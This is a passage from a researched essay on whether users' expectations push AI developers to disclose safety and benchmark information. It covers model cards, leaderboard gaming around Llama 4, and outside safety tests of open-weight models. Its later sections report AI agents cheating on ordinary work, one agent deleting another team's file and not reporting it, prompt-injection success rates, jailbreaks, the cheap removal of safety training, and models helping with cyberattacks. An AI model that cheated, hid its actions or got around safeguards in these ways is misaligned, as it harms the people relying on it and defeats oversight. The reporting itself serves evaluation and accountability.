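Downloads are also a crude measure of what users value. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text, such as whether a review is favorable. The more popular models did not necessarily perform better, and about 88% of the models' authors overstated performance in their cards. If downloads do not reliably track performance, which nearly every user cares about, a weak link between downloads and safety information may reflect careless choices more than what users want.

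### What keyword counts miss

Chae and colleagues' word lists are another reason for caution. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes every word that begins with "capabilit". A model card that mentions coding capabilities therefore counts as covering these dangers, which may help explain why 256 of the 500 models fell into this category. The list for information security includes "availability", and the one for environmental harm would match instructions for setting up a Python environment.

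The lists also miss real safety disclosure. They do not include "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), "refusal" or "red team". A card could report that the model resisted 97 of 100 jailbreak attempts and get no credit, while a vague promise about security and privacy would count twice. A short card that links to a long safety report would also score low.

The 75.2% figure appears to be based on the same lists. If so, it probably overstates how many popular models come with useful safety information. Miscounting also makes any real link between safety information and downloads harder to detect, so the near-zero result is weaker evidence against demand than it looks.

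Grading the content of each card avoids some of these problems. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated each topic in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards spanned many kinds of model, but the percentages may not hold for all of Hugging Face.

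Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in those cards, including 97 for usage information. Without standard headings, a downstream developer cannot tell at a glance that a safety section is missing.

### Whether users leave

None of these studies followed users after a model developer left out a safety report. The nearest evidence concerns a different grievance, which is that AI companies regularly retire old models and break the applications that still depend on them. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move a project off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Among the changes involving a model that had already shut down, 2,236 named its replacement. Only 8% of these moved to another company, and a further 16% added a second company's model alongside the first.

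Projects that reported a breakdown switched companies at the same rate as the rest, 7%. If breakdowns do not lead developers to switch, a missing safety document, which does not stop the product from working, seems unlikely to do so.

Developers can have more to gain by switching companies over safety reports than over model retirements, which favors disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all retire models, so switching among them does little to avoid retirements. But safety reports can differ between companies, and a developer who wants a good one could get it by switching. Even small losses can matter. In the earlier example, the company would publish if customers who brought in 3.25% of its revenue were ready to leave. Kim's 8% is well above that, but it is a share of projects, not revenue, and a company that loses some projects to its rivals may gain others from them.

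The data are also noisy. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model, though the share that switched companies was still 8% among those that named a replacement. The data also exclude companies that keep their code private, which may include many of the biggest spenders.

Developers can easily stay with their current provider. The typical model change added 14 lines of code, and most changes replaced a model with a newer one from the same company, even though these developers had to change models anyway and could conveniently have tried a competitor. By contrast, a downstream developer who notices a missing safety report usually has a product that still works and no deadline for changing anything.

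## Reproducing benchmark claims

The most common worry among downstream developers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues was that a model would perform worse than its maker claimed. If these developers' expectations can discipline model makers at all, they should do so over benchmark scores.

### How to check a score

A benchmark score depends on how someone ran the test as well as on the model. To check it, an outsider has to run the test again with the same:

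- **Model version.** One product name can cover several versions with different abilities.
- **Prompts.** Models often score higher if the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Tools.** A model that can run code or search the web has an advantage over one that can't.
- **Sampling settings.** The *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each answer, and a length limit can cut an answer off before the model reaches its conclusion.
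- **Scoring rule.** Some rules accept only an exact match, while others give partial credit or ask another AI model to judge.

Even a faithful rerun of a benchmark rarely gives exactly the same score. On a test of 500 questions, two runs of one model can easily differ by a point or two by chance. A ten-point gap suggests that the model or the setup was different, but doesn't show which. If the developer never published its prompts, it can always reply that whoever reran the test used the wrong ones.

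### What releases leave out

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a short standard format for reporting evaluations and tried to fill it in for three well-known models. The table shows what they found.

| | OLMo 2 (7B Instruct) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Often only in other papers or on benchmark websites | Missing for 5 of 11 benchmarks | Missing for all 13 benchmarks |
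| Prompting method | Hard to find, and different for each benchmark | Missing for many scores | Missing for all 13 benchmarks |
| Safety results | One average across six datasets | None | None, only a mention of an internal review |

OLMo 2's benchmark results are hard to compare with other models', even though its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, promotes open research. Its developers used eight worked examples for one math benchmark, 15 for a factual one and none for a test of general knowledge. The single safety average, 80.6, could also hide a very poor result on one of the six datasets.

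The three models are only an illustration, but *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the length limit from 95.6%. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

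That zero may partly reflect how the project collects data. It draws on leaderboards and on files from standard testing software, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in a long technical report.

Few people seem to check these claims anyway, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from different organizations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and some organizations used different settings, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that a claim was false. Readers can't tell which claims are false without knowing the settings.

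The project's website lists the missing details on each model's page. In its guide *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the site, advises developers to publish the version of their testing software, their settings and runnable code, and says most gaps take little effort to close. The site makes omissions easier to notice, but it gives no grades and imposes no other penalty, so it depends on users to act on what they see.

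### The Llama 4 ranking

The best-known dispute over a benchmark claim was about which version of a model had been tested. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating similar to a chess player's. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, it cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The version that developers could download was different.

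*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that testers soon noticed that the model Meta had entered on LMArena was not the one it released for free. The entry's name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a clue, but nothing told readers that the score did not apply to the free model. LMArena did not explicitly ban customized versions. Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it was testing many versions, that this one was optimized for chat, and that it was curious what developers would do with the open model.

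LMArena replied to "questions from the community" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

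The released comparisons showed how Meta's entry had won votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the entry's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* placed it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quoted an April 11 post on X that ranked it 32nd.

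Here community pressure worked within days and without any law. People noticed that the model Meta had released for download didn't match the answers on the leaderboard. They complained publicly, and Meta's model lost its high ranking. It helped that anyone could make this comparison, and that those who had chosen the model for its ranking had a selfish reason to do so. It also helped that a third party, LMArena, controlled the ranking and published both the evidence and the corrected score.

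### Private testing before release

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported a less visible problem. Using about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, the paper found that some companies tested several unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March.

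Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating includes some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and the company keeps the luckiest. If β̂ₖ is the measured rating of version k and the company tests N versions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The highest of several ratings is, on average, higher than any one of them would be alone. Suppose luck typically moves a rating by 10 points (one standard deviation). If the models are identical, the best of two ratings will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

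Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, and a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes. But a company exploits this kind of noise when it picks its best score.

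The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

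LMArena's estimate is more plausible if luck is the only factor. However, companies test versions that really differ, and a company that finds the one voters like best keeps that advantage even as more votes arrive. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. The Llama 4 case suggests that companies may instead find the version whose style wins votes. New votes also cannot correct the score of a version that nobody can download.

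Another disagreement was mostly about whether "open" includes open-weight models. LMArena put the share of open models on its leaderboard at 40.9%, disputing a claim that it was only 8.8%. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

Several of the researchers behind the study work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They started asking questions in November 2024, when Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few comparisons, and they believe their questions helped prompt LMArena to publish a more detailed policy that December. LMArena says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use them and that Cohere itself had tested nine such models in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory testing unreleased models, which suggests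 that not everyone knew this was allowed. The pressure on LMArena came from a rival with the staff and data for a long investigation, and few downstream developers have those resources.

### What LMArena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. LMArena announced preliminary plans that met some of them.

| Request | LMArena's response |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release, if the provider tested more than 10 versions in parallel |
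| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but an explicit statement that every provider may test several |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No commitment |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | No change, since showing the best models more often improves the user experience |
| List all retired models | Mark retired models explicitly |

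The last change addresses a gap. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, but the official list of retired models included only 47. The "provisional" label is weaker than they wanted, because the public still would not see the scores a company discarded. Meta's 27 versions would have triggered the label if they ran in parallel, but Google's 10 would not have.

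The criticism continued after the first news reports, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. But the planned changes covered only one leaderboard. In June 2026, more than a year after the Llama 4 dispute, Reuel and colleagues counted missing settings and found that almost all published results still lacked something needed for a rerun.

### Scores that nobody reruns

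Most models get far less attention than Llama 4. *Model Hubs and Beyond*, the study of 500 sentiment classifiers, gives an idea of what happens to their claims. About 60% of the models' cards reported no score. The researchers also excluded cards that used a different metric and models that failed to run, which left roughly a quarter of the 500. The 88% figure for overstated performance is the share of these remaining models that scored lower in the researchers' tests than on their cards.

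Almost none of the cards specified the test data, so the researchers substituted well-known datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news. A lower score on substitute data is weaker evidence against a card's claim than a failed rerun on the original data, because models usually do worse on unfamiliar text and an honest developer's model could easily have lost points. On a new set of Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 on the cards.

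Still, the study shows how a doubtful score can go unchallenged. These were the most downloaded models of their kind, yet their cards reported scores that nobody could properly check. A user who got worse results could not tell whether the developer had exaggerated or the data were harder, and probably found it easier to try another model than to complain.

### Whether testing leads to warnings

Pressure to publish reliable scores might also lead to safety disclosure indirectly, because a developer who tests a model carefully will learn where it fails. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) looked for this connection on Hugging Face. In June 2024, 15.9% of 456,545 ready-to-use models had evaluation results in their documentation, but only 2.2% had a completed section on risks and limitations.

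For a closer analysis, they kept the models whose size and training data were public. The abstract gives their number as 7,903, but the methods and results give 7,093. They then estimated an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bE + controls

Here p is the probability that a model's card documents risks, and E is 1 if the developer reported an evaluation and 0 if not. The estimate of b was 0.91, so reporting an evaluation was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks. This is equivalent to an increase from a 6% chance to about 14%.

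Large, experienced teams may do more of everything, including both evaluation and risk documentation. The equation therefore controls for the model's size, training data, subject area, age, likes and code activity, and for the developer's team size, type of organization and number of published models. It estimates how risk documentation differs between models with and without a published evaluation when they are alike in all these respects.

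Chakraborti and colleagues also studied 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that those with higher scores were less likely to document risks. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. After adding controls for the number of submissions, the numerical precision of the test and whether anyone had flagged the model for malpractice, the researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. About 8.7% of leaderboard models documented risks, so a model with that chance would drop to roughly 4%.

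This is discouraging, because that leaderboard had unusually strict reproducibility checks. Hugging Face staff tested submissions, and users reported models trained on the test questions. Yet the developers of the most successful models were the least likely to warn about them.

Chakraborti and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The controls cover only what Hugging Face records, which does not include how conscientious a developer is. A careful developer may both test a model and write about its risks, even if neither leads to the other. Hugging Face's template also asks for both, so someone who fills in one section may go on to the next. On the leaderboard, people who cared most about their rank may have put their time into raising scores and neglected documentation.

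The leaderboard result is also statistically fragile. At a rate of 8.7%, only about 70 of the 789 models would have a risk section, which is few for an equation with two dozen variables. Both analyses record only whether a risk section exists, not whether its warnings are useful.

### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 enough detail to understand the result.

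Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. A developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out, whereas the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, so those studies had something to report almost by definition. The comparison shows that detailed evaluation is feasible, but not that outsiders cover every model. (Whether outsiders can do the same for dangerous abilities is a separate question.)

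The change over time is stronger evidence because it compares developers with their own past practice. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 1 and Llama 2, 1 for Llama 3, and 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. Llama 4, whose ranking users disputed within days, scored 1. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These companies had shown they could publish such results, and users' expectations did not stop them from cutting back.

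Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who develop models at companies and nonprofits. The interviews are not a representative sample, but they help explain the decline. One company employee said that evaluations happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

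Sensitive content, such as toxic output, received the most consistent attention. One interviewee said that many businesses fear for their reputation and see toxicity as a corporate risk, while bias and uneven performance are less obvious to them. A chatbot that insults customers embarrasses the company, but the company may never find out that the chatbot gives worse answers to some groups of customers.

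## Open weights and independent safety tests

If a developer publishes no safety results, outsiders may still be able to test the model themselves. This is much easier when the weights are open, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run whatever tests they like and publish the results. Unlike customer pressure, this doesn't require the developer to agree to anything once it has released the weights.

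### What each part of a release reveals

Developers of "open" models release different things, and each tells an outsider something different about safety.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model behaves in any test, including after someone tampers with it | What it learned from, and which failures the developer already knew about |
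| Training code | How the developer tried to make the model refuse harmful requests | Whether that worked |
| Training data | Whether dangerous material, private records or benchmark questions went in | How the finished model behaves |
| Evaluation results | What the developer found in the tests it reports | Tests it ran and left out |

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model's behavior from its weights, but little about its history. The weights are a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them the full list of websites, books and chemistry papers used in training. They also don't show whether the developer tested the model for help with biological weapons, disliked the results and left them out of the model card. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights let outsiders look for "discrepancies between developer claims and actual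 behavior", but concedes that nobody can repeat the training without the data and code.

Undisclosed training history can hide safety flaws. Chae and colleagues point out that many developers train models partly on the output of other models, and rarely disclose this in any standard way. Suppose researchers find that one model gives unsafe advice about mixing medicines, and a second model was trained on its answers. If that training isn't disclosed, a clinic using the second model wouldn't know to check for the same flaw.

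### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the weights and the code. It does not have to release all the training data, but it must provide "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

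Critics wanted OSI's definition of open source AI to require the release of training data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their argument that withholding data undermines reproducibility, transparency and security. OSI replied in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that privacy law, copyright and other rights make large datasets very hard to distribute across borders. It expects that requiring all the data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, objected to drawing a single line between open and closed AI. He told ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that OSI should have helped to define a spectrum.

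The critics have the better case on safety, since a description of a dataset doesn't let anyone search it for dangerous material. But even with the full data released, a developer could meet the definition without telling anyone how the model fails, because the definition does not require safety results.

Many models advertised as open source don't meet even this definition. Meta's Llama models fall short because Meta does not disclose their training data, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* explains. Critics call this *open-washing*. The best-known evidence of it comes from Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), they and a colleague assessed how open early alternatives to ChatGPT were in their data, models, documentation and access methods. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024),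 the pair assessed more than 45 text and image systems on 14 dimensions of openness. They found that many supposedly open source systems were "open weight" at best, and that many developers withheld information about their training data.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believe that many of these developers want to avoid scrutiny. Their survey shows what the developers withheld but not why, and fear of copyright suits would produce the same pattern. In Europe, a company can also gain legally by calling its model open source, because the AI Act gives many open source models a documentation exemption. The company can then owe downstream developers less information than a closed competitor does.

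### Two government tests of open-weight models

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, downloaded them from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers and published its findings 22 days after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai had reported strong coding results but no benchmark results for cyberattack ability, the security of agents or safeguards against misuse. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, below the $500 million threshold above which California requires risk summaries.

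CAISI filled in much of what was missing.

| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Writing exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hijacking an agent through emails, calendar entries or documents | None of 31 public attacks worked. Attacks tailored to the model took more attempts than with other open-weight models, but fewer than with closed US models |
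| 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | The model refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose | The model never refused |
| Sensitive biological questions | The model answered more of them than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |

The results are mixed, and some would have been favorable enough to advertise. Downstream developers could also use them. For instance, a company building an email assistant would learn that the model resists known hijacking attacks fairly well.

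CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. It tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a company downloading the model would receive it, but tested the safeguards of closed US models with their filters on. The comparison is therefore between products as customers receive them. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own paid service, which might perform differently.

The second test took place before the weights were released. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with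 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and contained a path deliberately built in for the attacker. They also ran only some of their tests because of how they could access the model. Even so, a model that can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself is worth knowing about before anyone can download it. Moonshot went ahead and released the weights, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026). The release doesn't show that the company ignored the findings, since the institutes also reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models.

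Readers have some reason to be wary of CAISI. When it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue, in an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous". Developers outside the United States may suspect that such tests serve American trade policy. Because the weights are open, they can check part of the evaluation by downloading the same model and rerunning the public benchmarks. They can't rerun CAISI's tests of safeguards and hijacking, since CAISI keeps those questions private.

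DeepSeek's popularity is weak evidence of whether users care about such findings. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* described adoption as climbing "despite flaws", with downloads up more than 1,000% since January 2025. But that figure came from the evaluation itself, so it covers a period before users could have read the evaluation.

### Testing closed models

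Outsiders testing a closed model have to pay for each query and accept the company's terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict a researcher's account and that many block certain requests. These restrictions matter most for tests of dangerous behavior, because someone testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons sends the same messages as someone who wants to make them.

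Paid access also shows only what the model writes. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* studied why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games. It could change the setup and resample the models' actions, but without the weights it could not examine the models' internals. A company may also change a closed model between two tests, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that comparisons between open and closed models acknowledge how much less outsiders can observe of the closed ones.

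Companies give some outsiders more access than paying customers normally get. CAISI measured the abilities of closed US models with their filters switched off. *Enabling independent research* describes how Anthropic let three research institutions run their own studies of how people use Claude. Both kinds of access require the company's consent, which it can withdraw from a researcher whose findings it dislikes.

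Still, paid access is enough for some important tests. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has safety results for 78 models, though most were tested on only some of its 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

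| Closed model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three Google models show that a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. Small differences in the table are less informative because each figure averages 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. The rates also depend on how much cheating is detected. UK AISI, which uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests, treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

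Open-weight models did poorly in independent safety tests, so being easy to inspect evidently doesn't make a model safe. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more. The gap was wider on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

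Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor. Like CAISI, Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means nobody else can rerun the ranking.

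Members of the public supply some of the attacks. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. Entrants have had 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. This is probably the closest thing to a community producing its own safety information, though a company had to organize and pay for it.

### Cost, delay and missing evidence

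Running GLM-5.2 took high-end Nvidia chips, which few small firms have. They can instead pay a hosting company per query to use an open-weight model, but CAISI cautions that such services may give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Evaluators also need funding. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that Anthropic employees donated 32% of its 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees donated 6% from theirs. It took no money directly from AI developers and accepts none that would give a funder editorial control. But an evaluator funded this way would need courage to publish a finding that made its donors' shares worthless.

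Because evaluators have so little money, they concentrate on famous models. Gray Swan has produced 78 reports, but Hugging Face hosts vastly more models. A firm that builds on an obscure model will usually have to do its own testing.

Outside tests also tend to come late. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 during the 22 days between its release and CAISI's findings, and nobody could recall those copies afterward. Only the developer can be sure of testing a model before release. OpenAI did so with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI published this result, which was less awkward to disclose because it also found that other companies' open models did about as well.

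Moonshot's staggered release of Kimi K3 suggests an easy improvement. The company offered the model as a service 11 days before it planned to release the weights, which gave outsiders a chance to test the model while Moonshot could still change its plans. The institutes published their results four days before the planned weight release.

### Misuse and scrutiny

Critics of open weights argue that outside testing doesn't adequately make up for the added danger. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Others removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service, but a company can close that service or ban the customer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards intact, so the results show how easily people can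 misuse the model by prompting alone. A criminal who removed the safeguards could get more help from the model.

Defenders reply that open weights let many more people look for problems, including academics whose research requires access to a model's internals. They add that open models usually trail closed ones, by six months to a year according to the research group Epoch AI, so society has some time to prepare. In 2024 a US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

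That conclusion is now dated, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyberattack ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released only four months earlier. The argument that scrutiny improves safety is also weaker for models than for ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in open source software, the maintainers can fix it and most users will install the update. A model developer can fix the next version, but a criminal who has the old one will keep it. Scrutiny therefore helps companies choose a model more than it protects people from its misuse.

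### Whether outside tests lead developers to disclose more

Outside tests change the earlier inequality in two ways. Let p be the chance that an outsider finds and publishes the bad result anyway. The developer then suffers the harm d with probability p even if it says nothing, so publishing adds only the rest:

q × s × R > c + (1 − p) × d

In the version of the example where publishing does $5 million of harm, the company publishes only if customers who bring in 13.25% of its revenue are ready to leave. If there is an 80% chance (p) that outsiders will expose the failure anyway, the added harm from publishing falls to $1 million and the break-even point to 3.25%. A developer that expects outsiders to expose a failure has less reason to hide it, and may prefer to announce it together with a fix.

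But outside tests can also reduce s, the share of customers who would leave over a missing report, because customers can read the results elsewhere. If s falls from 10% to 2%, the company publishes no report in either case. It can also save the cost of testing by leaving the work to a government institute.

There is little sign so far that outside tests make developers disclose more. CAISI had been publishing evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Z.ai could have guessed that GLM-5.2 would be next. Z.ai still released the model without results in any of the three safety areas that CAISI later tested. This is only one company, and it may have had no results to publish. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models outsiders can test freely, all scored in the bottom half of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency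 Index* (2025).

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It could if customers use the rankings to choose a model. OpenAI already has a reason to advertise its 0.8%, and the makers of Grok have one to improve their 50.9%, but both companies can do so without publishing anything more about their own tests.

Downstream developers might therefore do best to ask for information that outsiders cannot produce, such as pre-release test results and the failures the company already knew about. These are also the easiest requests to refuse, because outsiders cannot tell whether the information exists.

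## Security researchers and disclosure deadlines

The strongest precedent for enforcing disclosure by expectation alone comes from security research. Researchers used to report a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, privately to the program's maker, or *vendor*. The vendor could then take as long as it liked to fix the flaw, since nobody else knew about it. Many researchers now attach a deadline to the report and publish the flaw when time runs out, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. They don't need a law to do this, and vendors usually meet the deadline.

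### From private reports to deadlines

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers reported flaws privately and let vendors decide when to publish. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws.

Other researchers preferred *full disclosure*, publishing all the details to everyone at once. Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* quotes a post in which Google contrasted this with "responsible disclosure", a common name for private reporting. Full disclosure gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but it also lets attackers read the details before users have a *patch*, an update that fixes the flaw.

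*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* with a deadline is a compromise in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed or announced period. Researchers have never settled on how long that period should be. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, record that CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors, began allowing 45 days in 2002. In 2010 Google and the security firm Rapid7 each chose about 60 days, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from the people who find them, chose about 182. None of the three offered verifiable evidence for its choice. By the time Google (2015) defended deadlines on its security blog, Yahoo allowed 90 days and the Zero Day Initiative had shortened its deadline to 120.

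Project Zero also chose a 90-day deadline and soon enforced it. In January 2015, when the team was six months old, it published a flaw in Microsoft's software for the second time before a patch was ready. Less than two weeks later, it did the same to Apple (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*).

The following month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix nearly ready. Judging by its totals up to July 2025, it had published 35 of its first 204 flaws (17%) without a patch before the change. Afterward it published 60 of 1,927 (3%) without one. Most of the improvement came from the 238 flaws that vendors fixed in the extra two weeks, as the share they fixed within 90 days hardly changed.

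### One report, day by day

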